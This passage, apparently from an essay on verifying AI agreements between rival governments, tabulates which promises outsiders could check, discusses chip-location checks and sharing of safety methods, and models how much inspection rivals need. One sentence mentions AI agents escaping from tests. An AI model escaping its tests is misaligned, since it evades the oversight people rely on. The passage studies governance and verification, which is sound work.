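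Still, some promises are much easier to check than others. This is a rough assessment of what outsiders could do with today's methods:

| Promise | What they could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Let others test released models | The models' behaviour, by repeating the tests | Systems that a developer uses only internally |
| Report serious incidents | Whether reports cover attacks that the victims noticed | Failures that only the developer saw |
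| Declare large data centres and allow visits | The buildings, their power supply and roughly how many chips they hold | Undeclared sites and computing rented abroad |
| Keep training runs below a set size | Little, unless developers open their computing records | Runs split between sites or disguised as ordinary work |
| Keep people involved in military decisions | Published rules and training | The software that units actually use |
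| Not build superintelligence | Construction and public plans | Research on better algorithms in existing data centres |

Declared data centres are the most promising place to start, because inspectors can count equipment without reading anyone's code. Companies are already developing part of what this would require. In November 2026, after the scandal over its chief executive, Nvidia said it would make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. These checks would help officials find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't show what a chip is computing. They also don't cover the Chinese processors that Beijing wants its companies to use instead.

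Rivals could share some safety methods without inspections. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing depended on how complex the methods were and how much the two sides trusted each other. Rivals can share simple methods fairly easily, but complicated ones require their engineers to work together closely, which risks exposing each side's secrets. A warning about one way that AI agents escape from tests might be easy to share, while help with securing a frontier model would reveal a lot about the model.

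Governments need more checking when they place a lower value on each other's victory. In the illustration, visits to declared data centres might satisfy two countries that value each other's victory at 80, since each needs only a 22% chance that the other is being careful. Countries that value it at 20 would cheat even if they were sure of each other's honesty, so their inspectors would also have to find undeclared sites early enough for the other side to respond.
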